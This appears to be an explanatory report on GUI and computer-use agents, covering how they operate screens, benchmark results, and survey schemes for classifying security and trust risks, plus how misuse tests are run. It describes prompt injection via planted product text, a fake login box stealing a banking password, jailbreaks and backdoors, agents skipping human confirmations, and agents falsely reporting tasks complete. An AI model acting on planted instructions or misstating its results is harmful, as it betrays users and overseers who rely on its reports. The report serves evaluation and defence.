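# GUI agents and their trustworthiness: the main risks and how they are tested

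## What GUI agents are and how they operate a screen

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates a computer or phone through its graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons, menus and text fields on the screen. Some developers call it a computer-using agent. In *GUI Agents*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) define these agents by the human actions they imitate, which are clicking, typing and navigating. The user gives a goal in ordinary language, such as "file my October travel expenses", and a large language model that can read images as well as text works out the steps. The agent receives a picture or description of the screen and responds with clicks, taps, scrolls and keystrokes.

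Most automation between programs uses an application programming interface, or API, which is a set of commands that one program offers to others. A shopping assistant that uses a shop's API sends a structured order and gets back a structured reply, such as an order number or an error code. It can do only what the shop's engineers chose to expose. A GUI agent doesn't need an API and can press any button that a person logged in to the same account could press. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, describes this as commercially attractive because developers don't have to build a separate integration for every application. This access also makes trust a practical matter, since an agent that can pay invoices through an account can usually pay the wrong invoice by mistake.

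Many agents can also write code and run commands, so the two approaches overlap. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) compares them on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The top models scored two to three points higher with code tools than through the browser, and an attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 with clicks. Because agents can use code instead of the screen, tests of screen skills can measure other skills. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks in OSWorld, a widely used test that puts agents in a real desktop operating system, need only a command line. In a further 30%, commands and short scripts can replace much of the clicking.

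Agents also differ by platform. Wu and Yang (2026), in *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk*, argue for treating web, mobile and desktop agents separately because they differ in what the agent can observe, what its actions mean, how much depends on information that isn't on the screen, the resources each step takes and the side effects it risks. A web agent can often read a page's code as well as its image, but most of the information that matters is stored on someone else's server. A phone agent usually sees one app at a time and works by tapping and swiping. A desktop agent may have access to files, installed programs and a command line, so one mistake can destroy work that has no backup.

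Before GUI agents, companies automated screen tasks with scripts and fixed rules. According to *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), these worked well for unchanging workflows but were too inflexible for anything else. Language models that could interpret images removed much of that rigidity. In October 2024 Anthropic had a "computer use" feature in beta testing. It ran only inside a virtual computer, with a few applications such as LibreOffice and a limited browser (Furze, 2026, *Computer Using AI is Solved*). OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 computer use model and Amazon's Nova Act followed in 2025.

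### The cycle of observing and acting

A GUI agent works in a loop. In one short illustrative task from Artificial Analysis, the agent gets a spreadsheet of office supplies that is missing the total for June. It must enter that total in cell C5 and save the file.

The agent begins with an observation, here a screenshot. On a web page it might read the page's code instead, and on many systems it can read the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements meant for assistive software such as screen readers. OSWorld supplies screenshots and offers the accessibility tree as an option, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). The code and the tree give exact labels but can be incomplete. For example, Office for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, a single area of painted pixels, so the page code doesn't contain the spreadsheet grid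 and the agent has to read the numbers from the screenshot.

Next the agent must match its intended action to the right element or coordinates on the screen, which researchers call grounding. In the example, the target is C5, and the agent outputs the pixel coordinates (210, 237). A model can understand the screen and still fail at this step. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes how AppAgent, an early smartphone agent, could identify the correct element but miss it by a small distance. Newer models are much more accurate. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test built from high-resolution professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% for that model and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

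Planning settles what the step is for. The model has to add 130, 52 and 18, and work out that typing 200 and pressing Enter will fill the cell. In a longer task the plan also has to carry earlier findings and the user's conditions forward, sometimes across hundreds of steps. (Models often produce the plan and the coordinates in a single response, so the order of locating and planning is partly a convenience of description.)

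The software around the model, which developers call a harness, then turns the model's output into real mouse and keyboard events. Artificial Analysis gave its agents fifteen browser tools for looking, clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs, plus one tool that ends the task and one that runs several actions in a batch. After a single action, the agent takes a new screenshot and can check whether the action had the intended effect. Batching saves time and money by skipping this check between actions, but every action after the first is based on an old screenshot, and the screen may have changed since.

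The agent must judge whether it has finished. An OSWorld run stops when the task is complete, when something crashes or when the agent reaches its step limit. In the office tasks the agent itself ends the run, and its judgement is poor. Artificial Analysis counted 400 runs that the agent ended itself without earning full marks. In 349 of them, the agent reported that the job was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points in each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, while inaccurate clicking was seldom the cause. AI Engineer's *Computer Use* points out that an agent can find a button without its click reaching it, and can deliver the click without completing the work.

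### A purchase as a decision problem

The spreadsheet is a forgiving example, because the screen displays nearly everything that counts. An online purchase does not work like that. The standard mathematical model for decisions on incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process, has a state, an observation, an action, a transition and a cost. With a success condition added it fits a GUI task, and the purchase gives each part something to do. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one electric kettle for under $40 and have it sent home. In the conventional letters for such problems:

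- The state $s_t$ is everything relevant that is true at step $t$. It includes the page in the browser, but also the shop's stock, the delivery addresses in the account, the credit left on the card and whether the shop's database contains an order.
- The observation $o_t$ is the part that reaches the agent, such as a screenshot of the checkout page.
- The action $a_t$ is what the agent does next, for instance a click on "Place order".
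- The transition $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The same click may create an order, run into a refusal from the bank, or do nothing because the page was still loading.
- The cost $c(s_t, a_t)$ is the price of the step in time and computing fees.
- The success condition $g(s)$ equals 1 if the state satisfies the request (exactly one kettle on order, under $40, the right address, payment accepted) and 0 if it doesn't.

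The agent chooses each action from the user's request $u$ and the history of what it has observed and done:

$$a_t = \pi(u, o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The agent's job is to end in a state where $g(s) = 1$ without accumulating too much cost. Success is a function of the state, but the agent never observes the state directly and has only screenshots.

Hidden state consists of facts that determine whether an action is correct but do not appear on the current screen. For example, an agent buying a kettle clicks "Place order" and the page shows "Thank you, your order is complete". Two minutes later, the bank rejects the card and the shop cancels the order. The last screenshot looks like success, but $g(s) = 0$ because the user will not receive the kettle. The screen can also show an error when the order has succeeded. If the page times out after the shop has recorded the order,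 the agent may click again and order a second kettle.

A confirmation page doesn't prove that an order succeeded. Suppose that 4 orders in 100 fail, and that half of the failures still produce the thank-you page. Out of 100 orders, 98 end on that page and 2 of those have failed, so an agent that sees it should estimate the chance of failure at about 2%. That may be acceptable for a kettle but probably isn't for a visa application or a payroll run, where the agent should check the order history, or its equivalent, before it reports success. Wu and Yang call this kind of check postcondition verification, and they treat verification as a separate layer of a GUI agent, alongside observation, grounding, planning, memory and execution. They also name belief-state tracking, in which an agent would keep a running estimate of the facts it can't see, as a direction for future work. Some of those facts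 won't appear on any screen, so the agent has to ask the user, for example when an account holds two addresses that could both be home.

### The products in December 2026

The large AI companies now sell GUI agents as part of general assistants. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers can use them in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, and developers can use them through the API to build their own agents. Anthropic offers Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's most capable generally available model is open to paying individuals, teams and enterprises, and to developers through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds. OpenClaw is an open-source alternative. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators,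 2026) describes Cowork, Codex and OpenClaw as systems that browse the web, manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop applications for a user.

Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have models with published computer-use scores, as do two smaller specialists, Simular and Yutori. Amazon aims Nova Act at companies that want to automate routine web workflows. Research on phone agents includes AppAgent and AndroidWorld, a test in an emulated Android phone. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* says AndroidWorld is saturated for specialised agents on simpler tasks within a single app, so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent can handle a job that runs across a phone's messages, maps and banking apps.

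An agent's reach depends more on what the user gives it access to than on the model. The uses OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra involve online forms, customer records, the calendar, email drafts, documents and software installation. An agent in a signed-in browser can act as the user on every site where the user is logged in, and an agent on the desktop may also have access to the user's files. Anthropic's 2024 beta could do little damage because its virtual computer held little of value. Vendors have since added confirmations and access limits, but an agent that does office work eventually has to use real accounts.

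### How much of the work they finish

Furze concluded in September 2026 that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved", which is about right for short tasks. When OSWorld launched in 2024, people completed 72.36% of its tasks and the best agent completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru. The project corrected the tasks in 2025 and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified. By August 2026, the best system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) scored 90.2%. Three models also scored 98% on the office tasks from December, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line.

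The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0, built by XLANG Lab and collaborators, appeared in June 2026 with 108 longer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. It includes 31 imitation websites, among them a bank, an email service and a team chat. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, pulling the right amount out of messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and recovering employee details from an old report. It must also react to an email that arrives halfway through and notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

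Each run produces two scores, which can differ widely. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints that the final state satisfies. The strict, or binary, score counts a task as complete only if every checkpoint passes. On a task with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that met 25 would get a partial score of 93% and a strict score of zero. Epoch AI charts the strict score, while Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard of published results, ranks by the partial score. The table shows a selection from Steel.dev's list as of 27 November 2026.

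| System | Partial score | Strict completion | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, on the subset that works offline |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
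| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |

The order of the rows means little because companies ran many of the tests on their own models, with different subsets, graders and settings. Scores can also depend heavily on how many steps an agent is allowed. On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scores 20.3% with 150 steps and 49.1% with 500, while GPT-5.5 rises only from 46.7% to 49.5%.

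On the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, a revised version of the test, Anthropic reports newer partial scores of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These can't go into the table above. Astra scored 72.6% on the offline set of version 2.0, so the same model gained about seven points between the two sets of published results. An unknown part of every other model's gain may have the same cause. But Fable 5.2 leads Fable 5.1 by six points when both are tested on version 2.1, which looks like progress. Anthropic's table has no strict completion rates for this version.

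For someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a whole job, the gap between its partial and strict scores is more informative than its ranking. In June the gap was 34 points for Claude Opus 4.8, and it is 36 for Fable 5.1, a much stronger model. Agents are completing more of each task but still often get part of it wrong. XLANG Lab and collaborators examined the June models' failures and found that the models dropped conditions the user had stated, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and spent under 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. Basic control of the screen was not the problem. The failures clustered in tasks that depend on hidden state. Later models score a good deal higher, but as long as strict scores stay below 50%, a user has reason to check the result of a long task.

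### Attacks, accidents and trust

All of these capability tests assume that nobody is trying to interfere, but an agent reads whatever appears on the screen, and other people write much of it. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In the kettle purchase, a seller could add a line to the product description saying that the buyer also wants a three-year protection plan. A person would recognise this as a sales trick, but the agent's language model receives both the user's request and the seller's text as input, and nothing in the format guarantees that it will distinguish commands from content.

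Testers measure such attacks with the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{trials in which the agent does what the attacker wants}}{\text{all attack trials}}$$

Testers define a "trial" in this formula in different ways. One may count each attempt separately, and another may count a scenario as lost if any of ten attempts succeeds. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the same agent's rate is 5% by the first method and $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, by the second. Testers also differ on whether the agent must finish the harmful act or merely start it, so two published rates are comparable only when they use the same unit and the same definition of success.

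An agent with a low attack success rate has good security, which means that it resists people who try to turn it against its user. Safety means avoiding harm, whatever the cause. An agent acts unsafely if it sends the kettle to a former address because that address came first in the list, even though no attacker was involved. It also acts unsafely if it commits fraud at its user's request.

Trustworthiness includes security and safety, along with qualities such as privacy and honesty, though surveys differ on its exact scope. An agent that resists the seller's trick, orders one kettle at the right price and has it sent to the right house could still violate the user's privacy by opening two years of purchase history it didn't need. It could also mislead the user by saying the kettle was on its way because it saw a thank-you page, when the bank had declined the card.

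## How the surveys divide the risks

Before testing a GUI agent, an assessor needs a list of what could go wrong. Researchers have published several such lists, mostly in surveys, but the lists divide the risks differently. Some sort them by the quality the agent lacks, others by the step at which it fails, the source of the problem or the platform. The choice matters because a risk without its own category is easily left out of a test plan.

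The general surveys of GUI agents help only a little in dividing up the risks. Nguyen and colleagues arrange the field by benchmarks, metrics, architectures and training methods. Zhang and colleagues trace its history, techniques and uses. *Towards Trustworthy GUI Agents* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) classes both surveys, and Hu and colleagues' 2024 survey of "OS agents" (agents that work through the operating system of a computer or phone), as mainly about how well agents perform tasks.

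Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS or Ultron*, come to a similar judgement. They compare ten surveys on six points, such as whether safety is the focus and whether the survey matches defences to threats, and give a tick only where the point is a central contribution. They give Zhang and colleagues no ticks, Hu and colleagues one, and themselves all six. They also chose the criteria, and authors tend to do well on criteria they choose. Still, readers who want a list of risks have to go to the surveys of trust and security.

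### A test case: paying an invoice

An example makes the schemes easier to compare. The manager of a small firm asks an agent to pay a $4,200 invoice from a printing company. The agent opens the invoice on a billing website, where a fraudster has planted a box that looks like the bank's login window. The agent types the firm's banking password into the box. It then opens the bank's real site, where the firm has two saved payees with the printing company's name, and picks the older one, whose account now belongs to somebody else. The bank's page shows "Payment sent", and the agent tells the manager that it has paid the printing company.

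This case contains four risks. The login box is a deception aimed at the agent. The password reaches a stranger, which is a loss of privacy. Choosing the wrong payee is unsafe execution, because nobody tricked the agent into that choice. The final message is deception by the agent, because it misstates what the agent achieved, even if the agent had no sign that it was false. The case does not include misuse, because the manager's request is honest. It would if the manager had forged the invoice and wanted the agent to move the firm's money to a private account.

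### Qualities and stages

In March 2025 Shi and colleagues divided trustworthiness into five dimensions:

- Security means protecting the agent against manipulation, unauthorised commands and data leaks.
- Reliability means that the agent works correctly as interfaces change.
- Explainability means that people can follow how the agent reaches its decisions.
- Ethical alignment means that the agent respects human values and cultural norms.
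- Evaluation means rigorous testing of how the agent behaves in realistic conditions.

Four of the items on this list, such as security and reliability, are properties of an agent, while evaluation is how people assess those properties.

The scheme handles most of the invoice example well. The fake login box and the lost password belong to security, and the wrong payee belongs to reliability. The false report is harder to place. Under reliability, Shi and colleagues discuss hallucination, where an agent's actions or interpretations don't match what is on the screen. But the agent's report matched the screen, which said "Payment sent". The relevant fact, who owns the account, was hidden state. The false report doesn't clearly fit under explainability either, because an agent can give a clear and orderly explanation of a payment that went to the wrong person.

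The 2025 survey discusses misuse in three places. Its security discussion covers attacks that get a model to do harm in a browser, its privacy discussion covers the use of agents to harvest personal data and write phishing messages, and a section on content safety covers harmful output. An assessor who wants to know whether an agent would help a malicious user has to consult all three.

In a February 2026 revision, Shi and colleagues replaced the five dimensions with three that follow the agent's working loop: trust in its perception, in its reasoning and in its interaction with the software. They called the mismatch that can arise between these the "execution gap". In the invoice case, perception failed when the agent mistook the planted box for the bank's. Reasoning failed when it chose between two payees without finding out which was current. Interaction failed when it typed a password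 into a page that didn't belong to the bank.

This makes faults easier to find and fix, because a tester can save the screenshot, plan and action at each step and see where they stop matching. The revision covers accidental failures as well as attacks. An agent that mistakes a planted box for a login window may also mistake a harmless advertisement for one, and the same repair could fix both. The revision reviews evaluation as a practice and no longer lists it as a dimension of trust.

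The drawback is that privacy, ethics and explanation no longer have top-level headings. Dividing risks by stage helps locate errors, but some harms involve no error. Suppose the crooked manager's agent reads the forged invoice correctly, plans the transfer sensibly and clicks every button accurately. All three stages have worked, but the agent has helped to steal $4,200. An agent can also invade privacy without making an error, for example by reading two years of bank statements, drawing correct conclusions from them and paying the right account, when it needed only one invoice.

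*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) avoids this choice by locating each of five qualities (safety, robustness, interpretability, accountability and security) at particular points between perception and action. An assessor could combine the two versions of Shi and colleagues' survey in the same way. If evaluation is left out, their four qualities and three stages make a grid of twelve cells, and an empty cell shows that nobody has tested, for example, the ethics of the agent's planning. A grid takes more work than a list, and some cells will be hard to fill with a sensible test.

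### Inside and outside the agent

Chen and colleagues divide threats by origin. Their survey, published in the proceedings of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has the most explicit description of its method among the GUI surveys. They searched academic databases and preprint servers for work from 2022 onwards and found more than 700 potentially relevant papers. They kept 124 after removing duplicates and papers that didn't deal directly with threats or defences.

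From these they drew eight intrinsic threats, which arise from the agent itself, and eight extrinsic ones, which start with an attacker or a user. They give each threat three labels. The first is its source, which can be the environment, the prompt, the model or the user, and they mark sources as primary or secondary. The second is the affected component, which can be perception, action or the "brain", their word for reasoning, memory and planning. The third, the threat model, is meant to identify where the threat originates. The table lists the sixteen threats with their primary sources and affected components.

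| Threat | Meaning | Primary source | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | | | |
| Interface understanding and grounding | Misreads or mislocates buttons, forms and icons | Model | Perception |
| Scheduling errors | Takes steps in the wrong order or at the wrong time | Model | Brain |
| Misalignment | Reasons in a way that doesn't fit the situation or the user's intent | Model | Brain |
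| Hallucination | Produces facts or actions with no basis in the environment | Model | Brain |
| Excessive context length | Accumulates more input than the model can handle well | Model | Brain |
| Social and cultural concerns | Fails to recognise or respect norms | Model | Brain |
| Response latency | Reacts too slowly | Model | Brain, action |
| API call errors | Calls a software function with wrong details | Model | Action |
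| **Extrinsic** | | | |
| Adversarial attack | Altered images, text or interface elements mislead the agent | Environment | Perception |
| Prompt injection | Planted instructions redirect the agent | Environment, prompt | Perception, brain |
| Jailbreak | Reworded requests get past the model's safety training | Prompt | Perception, brain |
| Memory attack | An attacker extracts stored records or plants false ones | Model | Brain, action |
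| Backdoor attack | Tampered training makes a hidden trigger cause harmful behaviour | Model | Brain, action |
| Reasoning gap attack | Conflicting images and text confuse the agent | Model | Brain |
| System sabotage | The agent damages the computer it runs on | User | Action |
| Web hacking | The agent breaks into websites | User | Action |

Even with sixteen classes, the failures in the invoice example are hard to classify precisely. The fake login box fits two classes. Chen and colleagues include deceptive pop-ups that send agents to phishing sites under adversarial attacks, and deceptive widgets and overlays that lure agents into unsafe behaviour under prompt injection. The wrong payee may be misalignment or a grounding error, depending on whether the agent reasoned badly or misread the list. Hallucination is the closest class for the false report, but it wouldn't cover an agent that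 had doubts about the payee and left them out of the report.

The survey has no class for the stolen password. It lists data leakage as a possible result of scheduling errors, API call errors and attacks on memory. This is a defensible way to list causes, but an assessor who tests all sixteen threats may never check how much private data the agent gives away when nothing else goes wrong.

The threat-model label is inconsistent. For extrinsic threats it is a type of person, and for intrinsic threats it is a phase or part of the agent's design, such as training, deployment or architecture. Seven extrinsic threats are labelled "malicious attacker" and only web hacking is labelled "malicious user". Yet Chen and colleagues list the user as the primary source of system sabotage, giving the example of someone who asks the agent for a command that overloads the computer and calls it a "stress test".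 An assessor who searched the threat-model column for misuse would therefore find web hacking but miss at least system sabotage.

The model also may not be the primary source of every intrinsic threat. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) sorts 335 failures in the software around GUI agents and traces 88 of them, or 26%, to observation, where the tools passed on evidence about the screen that was false, out of date or unconnected to the live target. In the desktop agent Clevrr-Computer, for example, one tool always gave the model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. If the agent then clicks in the wrong place, it looks like a grounding error by the model, but switching to a better model would not fix the tool.

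Two later schemes are meant to improve on the division between inside and outside. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds a third origin, interaction threats, which develop through repeated exchanges between the agent and its surroundings. In the invoice case, the fake box might accept the password, show an error and ask for a one-time code, so that each answer from the agent leads to the next request. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) drops the division because threats cross it. A malicious document comes from outside, alters the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later triggers an action that nobody authorised, so "external" describes only the first step. The paper instead classifies threats by the part of the system where they appear, the boundary they cross and the security property they violate. Under the last criterion, the stolen password can be classified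 as a breach of confidentiality.

Chen and colleagues also list 14 defences matched to the threats. Two of them, environmental constraints and input validation, limit or filter what reaches the agent and what it can do. Four work through prompts or training: defensive prompting, data sanitisation, adversarial training and continuous learning. Five watch or check the agent: output monitoring, model inspection, cross-verification by other agents, audit logs and explanations, and analysis of the links in a group of agents. The remaining three are better perception algorithms, a planning-centred architecture and compliance with predefined rules.

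Five of the 14 defences address prompt injection, but only output monitoring addresses system sabotage or web hacking, the two threats that come mainly from the user. Although Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well any defence works, these counts suggest that researchers have worked harder on protecting users from attackers than on stopping users from harming others. The survey relies mainly on public sources in English, so it may miss defences that companies haven't published.

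### What an attacker can reach, and on which platform

Security researchers tend to start with an attacker and ask what that person can control. Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) do this for GUI agents in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*. They tested attacks on OpenAI's Operator and several other agents. They assume a remote attacker who can write web pages, files, interface elements or tool output, but can't alter the model or break into the platform that runs it. The agent works in a session where the user is already logged in and doesn't have to sign in again between tasks.

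They find seven classes of risk:

- **Interface deception.** The agent plans from a still screenshot, so an attacker can show it a false button or change the screen between the look and the click.
- **Remote code execution.** A series of harmless-looking steps, such as downloading and saving a file, ends with the attacker's program running.
- **Exposure of the chain of thought.** The model's intermediate reasoning leaks, and an attacker can learn private facts from it or predict the agent's next move.
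- **Bypassing the human.** The agent skips a confirmation that the user was supposed to give.
- **Indirect prompt injection.** Instructions reach the agent through web pages, downloaded files or the state of the computer.
- **Identity ambiguity and over-delegation.** The system doesn't separate the agent's actions from the user's, and the agent can take powerful actions without a fresh check.
- **Content harms and emergent inference.** The agent spreads false information, fills private data into the wrong fields or combines scattered facts into something the user wanted to keep private.

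The fake login box is a plain case of interface deception. The identity class also covers a problem of attribution that the other schemes omit. The bank's records show a valid login and a payment in the firm's name, so if the firm disputes the payment, it may be unable to show whether the manager, the agent or the thief made it. Jones and colleagues connect this to the lack of a forensic trail, because a misled agent acts within a legitimate session and its actions look ordinary in the logs.

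The rest of the case mostly falls outside Jones and colleagues' scheme. Choosing the wrong payee involved no attacker, and the crooked manager isn't a remote attacker, since the request comes from the account holder. None of the seven classes covers a false report to the user. These limits are fair for a study of security, but an agent could pass every test on the list and still be unfit to pay bills. The researchers also keep the details of the systems they tested confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the findings apply. The classes should stay useful longer than the results on a 2025 product, because the researchers trace the problems to design. The agents didn't keep track of where their input came from, and nothing tied a button's label firmly to what the button did.

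Jones and colleagues call these risks unique to computer-using agents. That is too strong for prompt injection, which they themselves describe as a known threat that they extend. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) is more careful. It codes a threat as inherited if it carries over from the bare model with the same mechanism and effect, amplified if the surrounding software makes it more successful or widens its reach, and agent-native if it can't exist without memory, tools, a planning loop or a channel between agents. The survey covers 274 papers, and by its own account reasonable coders could disagree about whether a threat is amplified or agent-native.

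An assessor can use these categories to decide which old test results still count. Results from tests of the chat model remain informative for inherited weaknesses, but for amplified ones, someone has to rerun those tests with the agent's tools switched on. Refusal needs retesting because models that had learned to refuse harmful requests in chat carried them out in a browser, according to work cited by Shi and colleagues. An agent-native threat, such as a fake login box that collects a password, needs its own test.

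Wu and Yang divide the field by platform instead, and their reasons for separating web, phone and desktop agents apply to the invoice example. In a browser, the agent might notice from the web address that the login box belongs to the billing website, not the bank. A phone agent that sees one app at a time may have no address to check. On a desktop, the box might come from a program that can also read the firm's files. A good result in a browser is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle the same attack on a phone. The categories overlap, since a desktop agent usually has a browser too, and an agent might fetch a login code from a phone and use it on a computer.

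Dividing by platform helps a tester decide where to run a test, but not what to look for. But Wu and Yang also describe the field as moving from predicting the next action towards dependable execution, with more attention to verifying outcomes. In the invoice case, comparing the account number in the bank's payment record with the one on the invoice would have exposed both the wrong payee and the false report. Outcome verification comes closer to addressing deception by the agent than any class in the other schemes, though Wu and Yang present it as a remedy rather than a risk.

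### The schemes side by side

None of these surveys divides the risks into misuse, deception of the agent, unsafe execution, privacy and deception by the agent, so placing their classes under these headings takes some interpretation.

| Scheme | Misuse | Deception of the agent | Unsafe execution | Privacy | Deception by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2025: five dimensions | Spread over security, privacy and content safety | Security | Reliability | Security | Partly reliability and explainability |
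| Shi and colleagues, 2026: three stages | No stage fits | Usually perception, sometimes reasoning | Whichever stage failed | No stage of its own | No stage of its own |
| Chen and colleagues: sixteen threats | Jailbreak, system sabotage, web hacking | Mainly adversarial attack, prompt injection, reasoning gap attack | Most intrinsic threats | Memory extraction; otherwise a consequence of other threats | Partly hallucination |
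| Jones and colleagues: seven classes | Outside the scheme | Interface deception, prompt injection, code execution, bypassing the human | Outside the scheme unless an attacker causes it | Exposed reasoning, emergent inference | None |
| Wu and Yang: three platforms | No class | No class | Side-effect risks, which differ by platform | No class | Outcome verification, as a remedy |

Deception of the agent is the best-covered column, partly because it is well suited to experiments. A researcher can plant a pop-up and measure how often the agent obeys it. The column for deception by the agent is nearly empty.

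### Where the lists mislead

Several of the lists mix causes with harms. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, a backdoor is a cause, system sabotage is a harm, and excessive context length is a condition that may or may not lead to harm. If a backdoor makes an agent delete a firm's files, the incident belongs in two classes, and a count by class would include it twice. Shi and colleagues' 2025 scheme has a milder form of the problem, since one attack can be a failure of both security and reliability.

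Attacks and accidents also overlap more than the headings suggest. Ma and colleagues studied how unrelated content on the screen distracts agents when nobody intends harm. Chen and colleagues cite this study both as evidence of misalignment, an intrinsic threat, and under adversarial attack, an extrinsic one. Both citations make sense, because an attacker can exploit any distraction that occurs by accident. A tester who assigned distraction to only one class might omit the tests for the other.

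Chen and colleagues include response latency and system sabotage in the same list of sixteen classes, which can suggest that the two are equally important. They have a reason to include latency, since delays can be dangerous in financial trading or medical diagnosis. For the invoice, though, a ten-second delay is a nuisance, while a wiped disk could close the firm for a week. The amount of research behind each class also varies widely. Chen and colleagues cite one paper each for reasoning gap attacks, system sabotage and web hacking, and more than a dozen for prompt injection. An assessor has to estimate the likely damage for the particular job, because the number of classes or papers doesn't measure it.

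A list of symptoms doesn't identify their causes. An agent might send $4,200 to the wrong account because it reasoned poorly about payees, misread a list, relied on an outdated screenshot or used saved details that an attacker had changed. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty in diagnosing agents in general. It also offers evidence about where researchers look, comparing 397 failures from academic papers with 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. The academic failures tend to involve planning, reasoning, learning, perception and knowledge, while the GitHub failures tend to involve carrying out actions and the agent's tools, APIs and infrastructure.

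A survey built from papers reflects the academic emphasis, so tool faults are probably more common than the surveys suggest. GitHub reports are biased toward failures that programmers notice, such as crashes. A payment to the wrong account produces no error message and may never be reported. Neither the papers nor the GitHub reports show how often each failure happens in an ordinary office.

The surveys' largest gap is deception by the agent. Chen and colleagues list nine measures of safety and robustness, and none checks whether the agent's account of its own work is true. Yet false accounts are common, as Artificial Analysis's count of flawed office runs shows. One likely reason for the gap is that most of these schemes are organized around attacks or on-screen actions, which leaves out the agent's closing message to the user.

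That message greatly affects how much damage the other failures do. If the agent had written, "I entered the banking password in a box on the billing site, and I chose between two payees with the same name," the manager could have changed the password within minutes and called the bank about the payment. A manager told only that the agent had paid the invoice would probably learn of the problem when the printing company sent a reminder.

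### Choosing a scheme

Harms are the best starting point for deciding whether to approve an agent, because the people responsible for that decision are also responsible for the harms. A finance director can say how much a leaked password or a misdirected payment would cost, but few could put a price on weak trust in perception. The five columns of the comparison table are therefore based on harms, and the surveys help identify causes worth testing for each one.

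The best scheme for other tasks varies. A developer who wants to know why an agent picked the wrong payee should use Shi and colleagues' three stages, and should check the surrounding software before blaming the model. A security team preparing a browser agent for hostile websites will get more from Jones and colleagues, whose classes identify specific openings for attack. Chen and colleagues are the most useful for finding research on a known threat or a possible defence. Plans for a test environment should include Wu and Yang's platforms, to reduce the risk of approving a phone agent based on browser results. Shi and colleagues' original five dimensions are still a reasonable way to explain the subject to a board or a regulator, since they use words that people outside the field already know.

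*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) has a six-part scheme for recording failures in open agentic systems, which separates much of what the lists above combine. Each record covers what failed, the phase in which it failed, the trust boundary involved, the capability at risk, where someone can control the problem, and what kind of evidence supports the response. The invoice example should produce four records, one each for the login box, the password, the payee and the report. With only a single record headed "phishing", the firm would block the billing website but leave the outdated payee in the list for next month's invoice.

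## Testing whether an agent will help a user do harm

A misuse test finds out whether an agent will go along with a harmful request from its own user, such as paying an invoice that the manager has forged. (Harm that follows from an innocent request needs a different test.)

### How a misuse test works

The tester writes a set of harmful tasks and pairs each with a harmless task that takes nearly the same clicks. If the harmful task is to forge an invoice, the harmless one could be to create a genuine invoice for the same amount on the same billing site. The agent receives both tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a website or computer where a successful fraud takes no one's money. People or a second language model then read the record of each run and decide what the agent did.

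The tester should report four numbers separately:

- **Refusal rate:** the share of harmful tasks that the agent declines. A failed task can look like a refusal, so someone has to check that the agent really declined.
- **Attempt rate:** the share of harmful tasks on which the agent starts a harmful action, whether or not it finishes. An agent that tries and fails today may succeed after its next upgrade.
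- **Completion rate:** the share of harmful tasks that the agent finishes. This comes closest to measuring the damage a malicious user could do now.
- **Over-refusal rate:** the share of harmless tasks that the agent refuses because they resemble harmful ones. Without this number, an agent that refuses everything looks perfect.

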